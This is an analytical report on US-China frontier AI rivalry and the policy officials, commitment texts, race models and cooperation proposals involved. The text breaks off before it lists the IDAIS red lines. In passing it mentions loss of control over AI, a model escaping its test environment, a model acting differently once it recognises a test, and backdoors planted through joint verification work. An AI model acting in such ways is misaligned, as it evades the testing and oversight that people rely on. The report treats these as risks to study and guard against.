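# US-China rivalry in frontier AI: the prospects for cooperation and what Chinese official statements commit to

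## Who makes AI policy in Washington and Beijing, and what their statements can bind them to

The United States and China are home to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Chinese firms are some months behind American ones, and both governments regard the technology as a source of economic and military power and also as a danger. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The meetings produced a regular dialogue on AI and an agreement to set up a line for warning each other of serious incidents. How much further the two countries could go depends on their interests, how much each fears the other, which officials do the talking, and how binding those officials' statements are.

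### The vocabulary of the dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A single general-purpose model can write software, translate a contract and search a computer network for weaknesses, so governments find it hard to distinguish civilian versions from military ones.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run these models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips. Chips are physical goods that few companies can make, so governments can restrict their sale. The United States does this through export controls, which require a licence to sell listed goods and technology abroad, or forbid the sale outright. A trained model, by contrast, is a file. A closed model stays on its owner's servers. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters (its "weights"),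 so anyone with the hardware can run or modify it, and no government can recall it.

Race dynamics are a pattern in which each side speeds up, or cuts safety work, because it expects the other to get ahead. An example is a laboratory that drops three months of testing because it thinks a foreign rival is about to release something. The term doesn't cover two countries that invest heavily in AI for reasons of their own, such as growth or an ageing workforce.

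The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, the other responds in kind, and both can end up worse off although neither meant harm. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Frontier AI meets the second condition, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are being used to design drugs or cyberattacks. Export controls fit the pattern too, because an American official may sincerely see them as a precaution while a Chinese official may sincerely see them as an attempt to hold China down.

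### Which bodies speak for each side

Neither country has a ministry of AI. The work falls to several bodies, and they match up only roughly.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The President and White House staff | Xi Jinping and the Communist Party's Politburo Standing Committee |
| AI talks with the other side | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer | Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with the commerce ministry |
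| Technology strategy | The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios | Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, with the science ministry under Yin Hejun |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick | The commerce ministry |
| Testing and regulating models | The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Cyberspace Administration of China |
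| United Nations and treaties | The State Department | The foreign ministry |

Some of these pairs are unequal in authority. The Cyberspace Administration is a regulator that can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market, and it is also the office of a Party commission, whereas the American testing centre is a technical body that works largely by agreement with companies. The Chinese foreign ministry publishes most of China's international statements on AI, but it follows the Party leadership and does not control the country's laboratories or its chip policy.

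The US Treasury is the odd entry, since it neither tests models nor licenses chips. A senior administration official explained the choice to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, by saying that Bessent and Greer are "the point guys on China". The White House assigned the job by country rather than by subject, as Lutnick had led the AI discussions at a G20 meeting in North Carolina earlier that month. The Chinese side is similar. Caixin's *China, U.S. Trade Chiefs Discuss Ways to Boost Cooperation* (2025) calls He Lifeng "Beijing's top official overseeing economic and trade negotiations with Washington". The officials around him also come from economic ministries. Daily Sabah's *Top US, Chinese officials hold talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* listed a vice-minister of commerce, Li Chenggang, and a vice-minister of finance, Liao Min, at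 his meeting with Bessent in South Korea before the May summit.

So AI entered the relationship as an item of trade business. After a day of talks in New York on 20 September 2026, the official Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), first covered economic and trade issues and the carrying out of earlier understandings, and mentioned AI only in its last sentence. Four days later, a commerce ministry spokesperson called this the two countries' first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already met on AI outside that mechanism, in Geneva in May 2024, when White House security staff and the State Department led for the US and the foreign ministry led for China.

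By October 2026 the foreign ministry appeared to have stepped back. When a Bloomberg reporter asked its spokesperson, Mao Ning, when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, Mao suggested asking the "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). Spokespeople often deflect questions, so this is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the rest. Trade officials may not keep control of the subject. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint named He as the likely Chinese lead and Ding, who coordinates technology, AI and semiconductor policy, as a possible alternative. Kratsios and Yin might also attend. If Ding led the dialogue, it would include the person who can speak for China's AI programme and not only for trade.

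Having the trade channel lead has some advantages. It meets often (the September talks were its eighth round), its principals report directly to the two presidents, and its talks regularly produce results that leaders can announce. A specialist forum on AI safety would probably start with none of these advantages.

The drawbacks arise because the trade talks cover AI alongside other issues. The New York agenda also included rare earths, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), on Bessent's 10 November speech, lists the AI dialogue with tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods each way and Chinese purchases of American farm products. Negotiators who handle all of these together can trade one for another. One side could demand a tariff cut in return for a safety measure, and a dispute over tariffs could halt talks about dangerous models.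 Chips are the most awkward case, because China would naturally ask the trade team for them, but the Commerce Department, not the Treasury, writes the American rules.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that a lack of institutional competence, as well as mistrust, will hold back an AI safety dialogue. Neither government has an institution that combines the ability to evaluate models, authority over national security, knowledge of industrial policy, diplomatic coordination and access to top leaders. On that view, replacing the Treasury with another single department would not solve much. Neither the State Department, which can draft a treaty, nor the testing centre, which can test a model, can do both.

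### What force a statement carries

Governments state their intentions on AI in many kinds of text, and news reports tend to call all of them "agreements". The list below ranks them roughly from most to least binding.

1. Treaty: a written agreement under international law that binds every state which has consented to it. The United States and China have no treaty with each other on AI.
2. UN General Assembly resolution: a recommendation that member states adopt by vote or by consensus. The Assembly can set the UN's own budget, but it cannot order a member to regulate a model.
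3. Joint statement: one text, in the same words, that all the parties have approved. Both countries put their names to the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023.
4. Outcome list: an itemised account of what two sides settled, which each government usually issues in its own version.
5. Unilateral initiative: a programme that one government announces and invites others to support, such as China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.
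6. Readout: a government's own summary of a meeting, which the other side has not necessarily agreed.
7. Spokesperson's answer: a reply to a reporter, which the same spokesperson can refine the next day.

The middle of this ranking is debatable. A General Assembly resolution has the support of most countries, but a joint statement by two presidents may matter more to both sides because it names exactly the parties whose conduct is in question.

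The first item, a treaty, creates a binding commitment, which is an obligation under international law. A state that breaks it commits a legal wrong, and other states may demand a remedy. Nearly everything below it on the list creates at most a political commitment, a public promise that carries no legal duty. Breaking one can still damage a state's reputation and make the other side less willing to deal with it again. Whether a document is binding depends on whether the states meant to bind themselves, not on its label. The International Court of Justice held in 1994 that signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain amounted to a binding agreement, and in 1974 it held France to public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Nothing in the 2026 texts on AI suggests that either government meant to bind itself.

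Between great powers, though, the legal difference between a treaty and a political commitment matters less than one might expect. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so a broken treaty would seldom reach a judge. Countries can also leave treaties lawfully, as the United States did in 2002 when it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after six months' notice. Political commitments, meanwhile, can change behaviour for a time. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. Security firms then saw fewer Chinese intrusions, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

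An American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so presidents prefer agreements that don't require that vote, though their successors can drop them. In China, the legislature's standing committee ratifies treaties, but a statement from Xi can direct every ministry without ratification. A Chinese text that isn't internationally binding may therefore still guide Chinese officials.

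The September 2026 summit shows why exact wording matters. The American outcome list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, prints the two AI passages together. They are nearly identical, and both include a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. But the American version schedules the next exchange "by" November 2026, while the Chinese version schedules it "in" November.

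The American text calls the talks a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, while the Chinese text calls them a China-U.S. AI Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's eight points include no such agreement, and Xinhua went on writing "AI".

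How firmly a statement like these commits anyone depends on who is bound, to do what, by when, and who checks. The AI item binds the two governments to exchange views and set up a channel, but it gives a date only for the first task, and nobody checks either one. The trade item in the same Chinese list is firmer because it includes a sum of money and the two presidents "give instructions" that their officials carry it out. Elsewhere the two sides only "note" or "recall" something or, in the eighth point, welcome two giant pandas to Atlanta.

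Statements lower in the ranking commit the two governments to even less. After the Geneva talks of 2024, the two sides issued separate readouts and no joint statement. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American readout called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese one called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". In diplomatic usage, "candid" generally signals disagreement. In an answer reprinted from Xinhua in Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said it was willing to maintain exchanges with the United States but made no commitment.

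A minister's televised remark also belongs at this level, however important its subject. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That is one participant's oral account. A written text would have to define "having a part", which could mean approving each strike or only switching the system on.

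### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, who can commit their governments. Track 1.5 talks bring together officials and outside experts, with the officials often attending in a private capacity so that they can explore ideas without committing their governments to them. Track 2 talks are only between outside experts, such as academics, retired officials and company scientists. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit* describes Track 2 talks in which Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft, met counterparts from Tsinghua University and major Chinese AI companies to discuss the safety of frontier models and technical guardrails. A paper that such a group signs does not commit any state to anything. It is useful because it contains technical detail that trade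 negotiators lack, and because someone may take it into an official meeting.

### Where opinion divides

Whether the United States and China are in an AI race is disputed. The Trump administration has rejected calls from the AI industry to slow down, arguing that the United States is in a fierce race with China. Curi and Caputo note that the Chinese foreign ministry also pushed back on those calls, but it did so by warning against "fear-mongering" and asking for open development that benefits everyone. Governments can refuse to slow down for different reasons, so it would take evidence beyond these refusals to show that the two are pursuing the same goal.

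Chip controls divide people who otherwise agree. Bessent said in May that China wanted to discuss guardrails because of the American lead, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). If he is right, controls that protect the lead also encourage China to negotiate. But if the controls persuade Chinese leaders that American talk of safety is a cover for containment, they discourage China from negotiating. The Shenzhen summit left the chip dispute unchanged, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

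Opinions also differ on what the talks and texts have achieved so far. After the May summit, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the two leaders with moving toward a more pragmatic approach to AI. The introduction to DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

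When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails. In November, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two presidents as taking opposing positions. But a call for cooperation is easy to make, so Xi's should be checked against what China builds, sells and regulates, and Trump's refusal against what American agencies do.

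The last dispute is over verification, or how one party to an agreement can check that another is keeping it. AI development is harder to inspect than missile silos, because a model's weights fit on a few storage drives and a training run leaves few outward signs beyond the chips and electricity it uses. Even the modest incident channel raises a version of this problem. When the two governments announced it, Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would call for its use or what each side would have to tell the other.

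## The case for winning first and keeping agreements to a minimum

The Trump administration wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI and to accept no international rules that could slow American companies down. After the September 2026 summit, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's technology policy office, said that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Some people in AI companies and in Congress also want an American lead, but mainly because they think it would allow time to make the technology safe.

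### The policy in the administration's own words

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, whose introduction says that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Two of the plan's three parts deal with domestic innovation and infrastructure, and the third deals with international diplomacy and security. The third part has seven aims, including exporting American AI to allies, countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, tightening export controls, and keeping the US government at the forefront of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, but none of the seven is an agreement with China.

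The plan tells American officials to "vigorously advocate" in international bodies for the kind of governance Washington prefers, rather than to leave those bodies. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* quotes that passage with approval. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) is more critical, noting that countries worried about their sovereignty may prefer Chinese open-weight models to a contract with an American provider.

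Trump made this case at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and likened people who warn about the technology to people who warned about global warming (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). But he promised some oversight through the Justice Department (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He also said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and claimed a large lead over China, according to a Fox News account cited in Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026).

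Reports differ on what Trump opposed in his remarks in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the leaders' meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, say he opposed "globalist" efforts, as does Anadolu Agency's Turkish report of the speech (2026). "Robust" would cover domestic law as well. "Globalist" fits the UN speech better and is probably what he said. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said that its bad elements needed very careful management. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account of his meeting with Xi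 even says he called for cooperation on AI.

### The argument in steps

Put at its strongest, the case runs like this:

1. Advanced AI may decide which countries hold military and economic power.
2. A country that is ahead can afford to slow down and fix dangerous faults, while a country that is level with its rival cannot.
3. China would use talks to catch up, or would sign an agreement and not keep it.
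4. Global bodies would constrain the United States, where companies work under public scrutiny, more than China.

If these arguments are right, the United States should protect its lead and agree to little more than exchanging views and warnings. The administration's texts focus on national power and global bodies, while the argument that a lead gives time for safety work comes mostly from AI companies.

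### Power

The most concrete evidence that a lead confers power comes from hacking. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and banks and other companies had to make urgent repairs, as Lawder reported. A government that had such a model months before its rivals could repair its own networks first and break into theirs in the meantime. The lead might also grow. If AI models do much of the work of building their successors, the country with the best models would improve them fastest, and a gap of a few months could become impossible to close.

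The commentator Stefan Bauschard, in *The Race to What?* (2026), accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what it would mean to lead: in which capabilities, by how much, and for how long? National power also depends on factories, energy, minerals, engineers and allies, which a slightly better model doesn't supply. His argument has some historical support, since the Soviet Union took control of Eastern Europe while the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949.

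Supporters of the race can answer that AI is more general than a bomb and could also speed up manufacturing and energy production. Bauschard replies by asking why we should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh everything else, and this seems to me the hardest objection to meet. A small lead matters most in the scenario where losing control of the technology is also most likely. The whole case therefore depends on the second step, about safety.

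### Time for safety

Suppose American developers are six months ahead and both countries progress at the same speed. The Americans could stop for three months to fix a fault and still be three months ahead, or work at half speed for a year before China caught up. If they had no lead, any delay would put them behind.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in a paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. By September he was giving more weight to caution, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically fast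 since about the summer and that developers must slow down and "make wise use of the time we gain".

He also asked for independent evaluators to have full access to the leading laboratories. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call, but Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown, as Roytburg reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). On 23 September Altman and Amodei asked the UN Security Council for global cooperation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

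In Congress, Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, took a similar position in June 2025. At a hearing on why American AI must lead, he said nobody should release a powerful AI system, American or Chinese, before knowing it was safe.

These people disagree with the White House about what the lead is for. After Amodei's essay, Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president, Roytburg reported. The companies also have interests of their own. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two firms were trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules.

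A lead improves safety, though, only if someone plans to use it to slow down. The Action Plan calls for investment in controlling AI systems and understanding how they work. That research is useful, but it uses none of the lead if development continues at full speed. The plan's official summary gives no condition under which developers should slow down, and Trump told the UN that he would not "stifle growth". It is also unclear who would decide to slow down. No single American institution is clearly responsible for decisions about releasing models, according to Asia Society, and the testing process that a June 2026 executive order began is voluntary and incomplete.

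Competition inside the United States makes this worse. A company that slows down alone loses ground first to its American rivals, so using the national lead to slow down would require an agreement among the companies or a government order, and governments are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If Congress takes longer to act than the lead lasts, the time the lead provided is wasted.

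The administration's defenders have one good example. According to Roytburg, the administration held up the release of Mythos, so Washington can delay a model when it wants to. But one intervention does not amount to a plan, and other companies cannot tell from it what would lead the government to intervene again.

Some people who worry about safety reject this framing. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong reply to Amodei's January essay, supports export controls but objects to his adversarial tone and to what it sees as a commitment to racing. On this view, a company that says others will go ahead regardless makes them more likely to do so.

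### Catching up and cheating

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that Amodei's proposal would help China, even though it is meant to preserve a lead over that country. Vice-President J.D. Vance raised the same worry in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times, when he asked what would happen if the United States paused and China did not.

One reason to keep agreements to a minimum is that rivals may not keep them. By American accounts, the 2015 understanding on commercial hacking did not last, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Talks can also reveal useful information. To explain a safety test, an American expert may have to describe what the model can do, and some techniques that make a model follow instructions reliably also make it a better product.

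How much the risk of cheating matters depends on the agreement. If American companies slow down alone, China gains whatever time they give up. A limit on both countries that inspectors could check would not have that effect, and a rival would learn very little about how to build a model from a warning that one had escaped its test environment. The fear of cheating is therefore a strong argument against limits that nobody can verify, but a weak one against talking. China has no agreement with the United States that limits AI development, so it has no record yet of keeping or breaking one.

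Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. It recommended that officials use the September dialogue to define urgent safety concerns, share AI research and discuss slowing down together. Sharing research raises the most worry about helping China catch up, but negotiators could drop it and keep the other two proposals.

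### Global bodies

*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a speech given in New Delhi in February, explains why Kratsios opposes global governance of AI. He said that AI rules should serve particular people and so "must be local". He argued that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also warned that central control in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. He preferred domestic regulation by sector and by use.

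His speech did not go quite so far as to claim that such bodies would hurt the open country more. American companies face courts, reporters and employees who speak out, so an international rule would probably affect what they do. Outsiders would find it much harder to learn whether a Chinese laboratory was following the same rule.

But no global body can impose a rule of this kind on the United States, which has a veto in the Security Council and would have to consent to any treaty. Global bodies exert influence more slowly, through technical standards and the habits of governments that buy AI, and a country that stays away loses its say over both. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expected China to gain influence in international organisations as the United States dismissed global governance, though he added that the organisations might matter less.

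China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026, when 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to set it up. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) argues that Washington made a better offer on 2 September, when ministers from the G20 group of major economies, including China, agreed on a statement in favour of innovation. The administration evidently objects only to multilateral texts that could restrict AI.

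That leaves dangers that cross borders. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, responding to an earlier statement by Kratsios, asked how national sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic engineered abroad with AI's help. Kratsios could reply that governments can handle such threats in direct talks. That would be a fair answer, but he would be conceding that the United States needs some agreements, above all with China.

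### Negotiating from ahead

Bessent made a version of that concession during the Beijing summit in May 2026, when he claimed that the American lead had brought China into talks. Lawder reported that Bessent told CNBC keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and doubted that the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead. This argument makes the lead a reason to negotiate. The leading country has something to offer, and if it expects the gap to narrow, it should get the best terms by negotiating early.

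Bessent seemed to be thinking more of exporting American rules than of bargaining over them. He said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the models and "roll those out to the world".

Nobody can test his claim directly, since China has not been ahead. The nuclear precedent is evidence against it. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan in 1946, when it alone had the bomb. The Soviet Union refused terms that would have left it without a weapon while the Americans still had theirs, and tested its own three years later. The first treaty limiting the two countries' strategic arms came in 1972, when they were roughly equal.

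China could see a permanent American lead much the same way. When Amodei called in September for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, the Chinese foreign ministry objected within days, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The protocol that Bessent described the two delegations discussing in May was an easier subject, because both governments have reason to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models, whoever is ahead. A limit on development is much harder to ask of China because it could leave the country permanently in second place.

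## The case for agreements between rivals, from shared warnings to binding limits

People who want agreements with China argue that each country has selfish reasons to hold back if the other does too. They rarely claim that the two governments trust each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) names three ways in which racing could end badly for the United States: it could lose the race, it could provoke a war that might turn nuclear, or humans could lose control of AI. A larger lead reduces only the first risk. War and loss of control would hurt both countries whoever was ahead, so they are the natural subjects for an agreement.

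### A game with two players

Suppose the US and China must each choose between caution and racing. If both are cautious, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Each country gets more by racing whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Vice-President Vance's worry about a one-sided pause fits this pattern.

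Now add a chance, d, that racing causes a disaster, such as the loss of control over an AI system, which leaves both countries with 0. The chance is the same whether one country races or both do. A country's average payoffs become:

| Its own choice | If the other is cautious | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 3 | 0 |
| Racing | 4(1 − d) | 1 − d |

Racing against a cautious rival now yields 4(1 − d), which falls below 3 once d exceeds 1/4. Then neither country gains by breaking a mutual pause, so the pause is stable. But mutual racing is also stable, because a country that holds back alone still gets nothing. Each country would rather hold back but fears that the other won't.

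The greater the danger, the less trust they need. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, caution is worth 3p on average and racing is worth (1 − d)(1 + 3p). At d = 1/2, caution is better whenever p is above 1/3, so it can make sense for a country to hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race. At d = 0.3, it needs to be about 78% sure that its rival will hold back. Evidence that the technology is dangerous can therefore make up for some lack of trust.

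Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a frontrunner and a laggard in a fuller version of the game. They assume, based on surveys of AI researchers, that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the simple game, that risk is too low to keep a pause stable. But they also allow a catastrophe to be worse than defeat. If it were worth −3 to each country instead of 0, a 15% risk would be just enough to keep the pause stable.

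Their model produces four situations: both countries pause, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. American opponents of a pause fear the last. In the model, both are most likely to race when they are nearly level, and a smaller prize for the winner makes a pause easier to keep. Roussel and colleagues also argue that people increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the two leaders' opinions matter most, and Trump has called the existential threat a hoax.

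The argument also assumes that governments care about their own outcomes, not only about doing better than the other side. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead defines a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. In the extreme case, where each country in the simple game counts only the gap between the two payoffs, mutual caution and shared disaster both score 0, and racing is the better choice at any risk of disaster short of certainty. No real government judges outcomes quite this way, but one that seeks dominance in AI, the goal set out in the Action Plan, comes closer than one that wants to be safe and rich.

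### How much rivals should know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents the best-known model of an AI race, suggests that openness between rivals would not calm the race, even if doubt about the other side drives it. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and then avoids disaster with probability s. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the enmity between them.

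In this model, less enmity always lowers the risk of disaster and having fewer teams usually does, but knowledge of capabilities raises it. Suppose two teams have the greatest enmity the model allows (e = 1) and µ = 2. If neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, the formulas give a risk of 33%. If each also knows the other's, the risk is 42%, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

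Even in this model, secrecy between rivals isn't always safer. At e = 1/2 and µ = 1/2, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

Their model also leaves out luck, since the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let a small lead improve a country's odds without guaranteeing victory. When rivals know each other's capabilities, those who find that they are far apart compete less, while those who find that they are close cut corners. The calming effect is larger unless a small lead nearly settles the race. To illustrate the harm ignorance can do, the paper cites the Manhattan Project, which pressed ahead partly because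 the Americans didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

Whether the United States and China should reveal their progress depends on whether a lead of a few months would be decisive. Trump has implied that it would, and if so, openness is dangerous. But companies in both countries already publish test scores, so much of this information is public. The models of this choice also cover only knowledge of capability, not warnings of accidents.

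The size of the gap between rivals also affects the risk, and the models only partly support the American case for a long lead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology alone until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work in which a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when the rivals are very hostile. Export controls could therefore raise the risk they are meant to reduce if they widen the gap and deepen the hostility.

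*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) suggests a form of restraint that might better suit the side that is behind. It models two companies, with safety research advancing at a fixed pace. The company behind always races. The leader advances a chosen distance beyond safety research, then stops until either the research or its rival catches up. Applied to countries, a rule like this would not leave China permanently in second place, which is why the present White House would strongly oppose it.

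### Warnings and shared research

Under the least demanding proposals, the two governments would warn each other of accidents and study safety together, and neither would have to slow down. They took an official first step in September by agreeing to an incident channel, and American specialists discussed how to use it at a Brookings Institution event in October. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing", which would begin with a few worrying incidents, including ones already in the news, and leave detailed disclosure rules for later. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either side, for example by covering how to test a model that behaves differently once it recognises a test.

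Chinese and Western scientists have cooperated on some AI safety research for years. Both served on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which includes assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most such papers have no foreign author.

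Critics object that joint research would leak capability to China. Bucknall and colleagues split this worry into four. Joint work might advance the whole field's most dangerous abilities, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets from other areas of national security, or let a hostile partner plant a hidden flaw. How serious these are depends on the subject:

| Area | What the rivals would work on | Main danger |
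|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Ways to confirm a claim, such as how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a partner hides a backdoor |
| Protocols | Common procedures and definitions, such as what counts as an AI incident | A country bends the standard to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared software and computing clusters | Either side uses the same tools to build stronger models |
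| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | Methods that bring out a model's best performance also improve it |

They judge verification methods and protocols the easier places to start. Most verification research confirms facts that the developer already knows, and protocols mostly consist of common practice written down. Sharing evaluation methods, however, might leak ways to improve a model. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, so the same instruction served both to test a model and to make it more useful.

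The objection is therefore stronger against some projects than others. Negotiators can also limit what an exchange reveals. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong wants scientists from both countries to work out how to run independent checks without exposing model weights or trade secrets. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against backdoors by developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Some information would still leak, especially if inspectors entered data centres.

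A country could agree to restraint in exchange for shared knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered countries without nuclear weapons a similar deal. When the reward for being first is large, however, the model's pact holds only if the gap between leader and laggard falls within a certain range. China would also have to accept the laggard's role, and it has little reason to do so while catching up.

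### Red lines

A red line prohibits a specific action or capability for all AI systems but doesn't otherwise restrict competition. The best-known list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a Track 2 series. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started it in October 2023 with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

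The group drew up five lines in Beijing in March 2024. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

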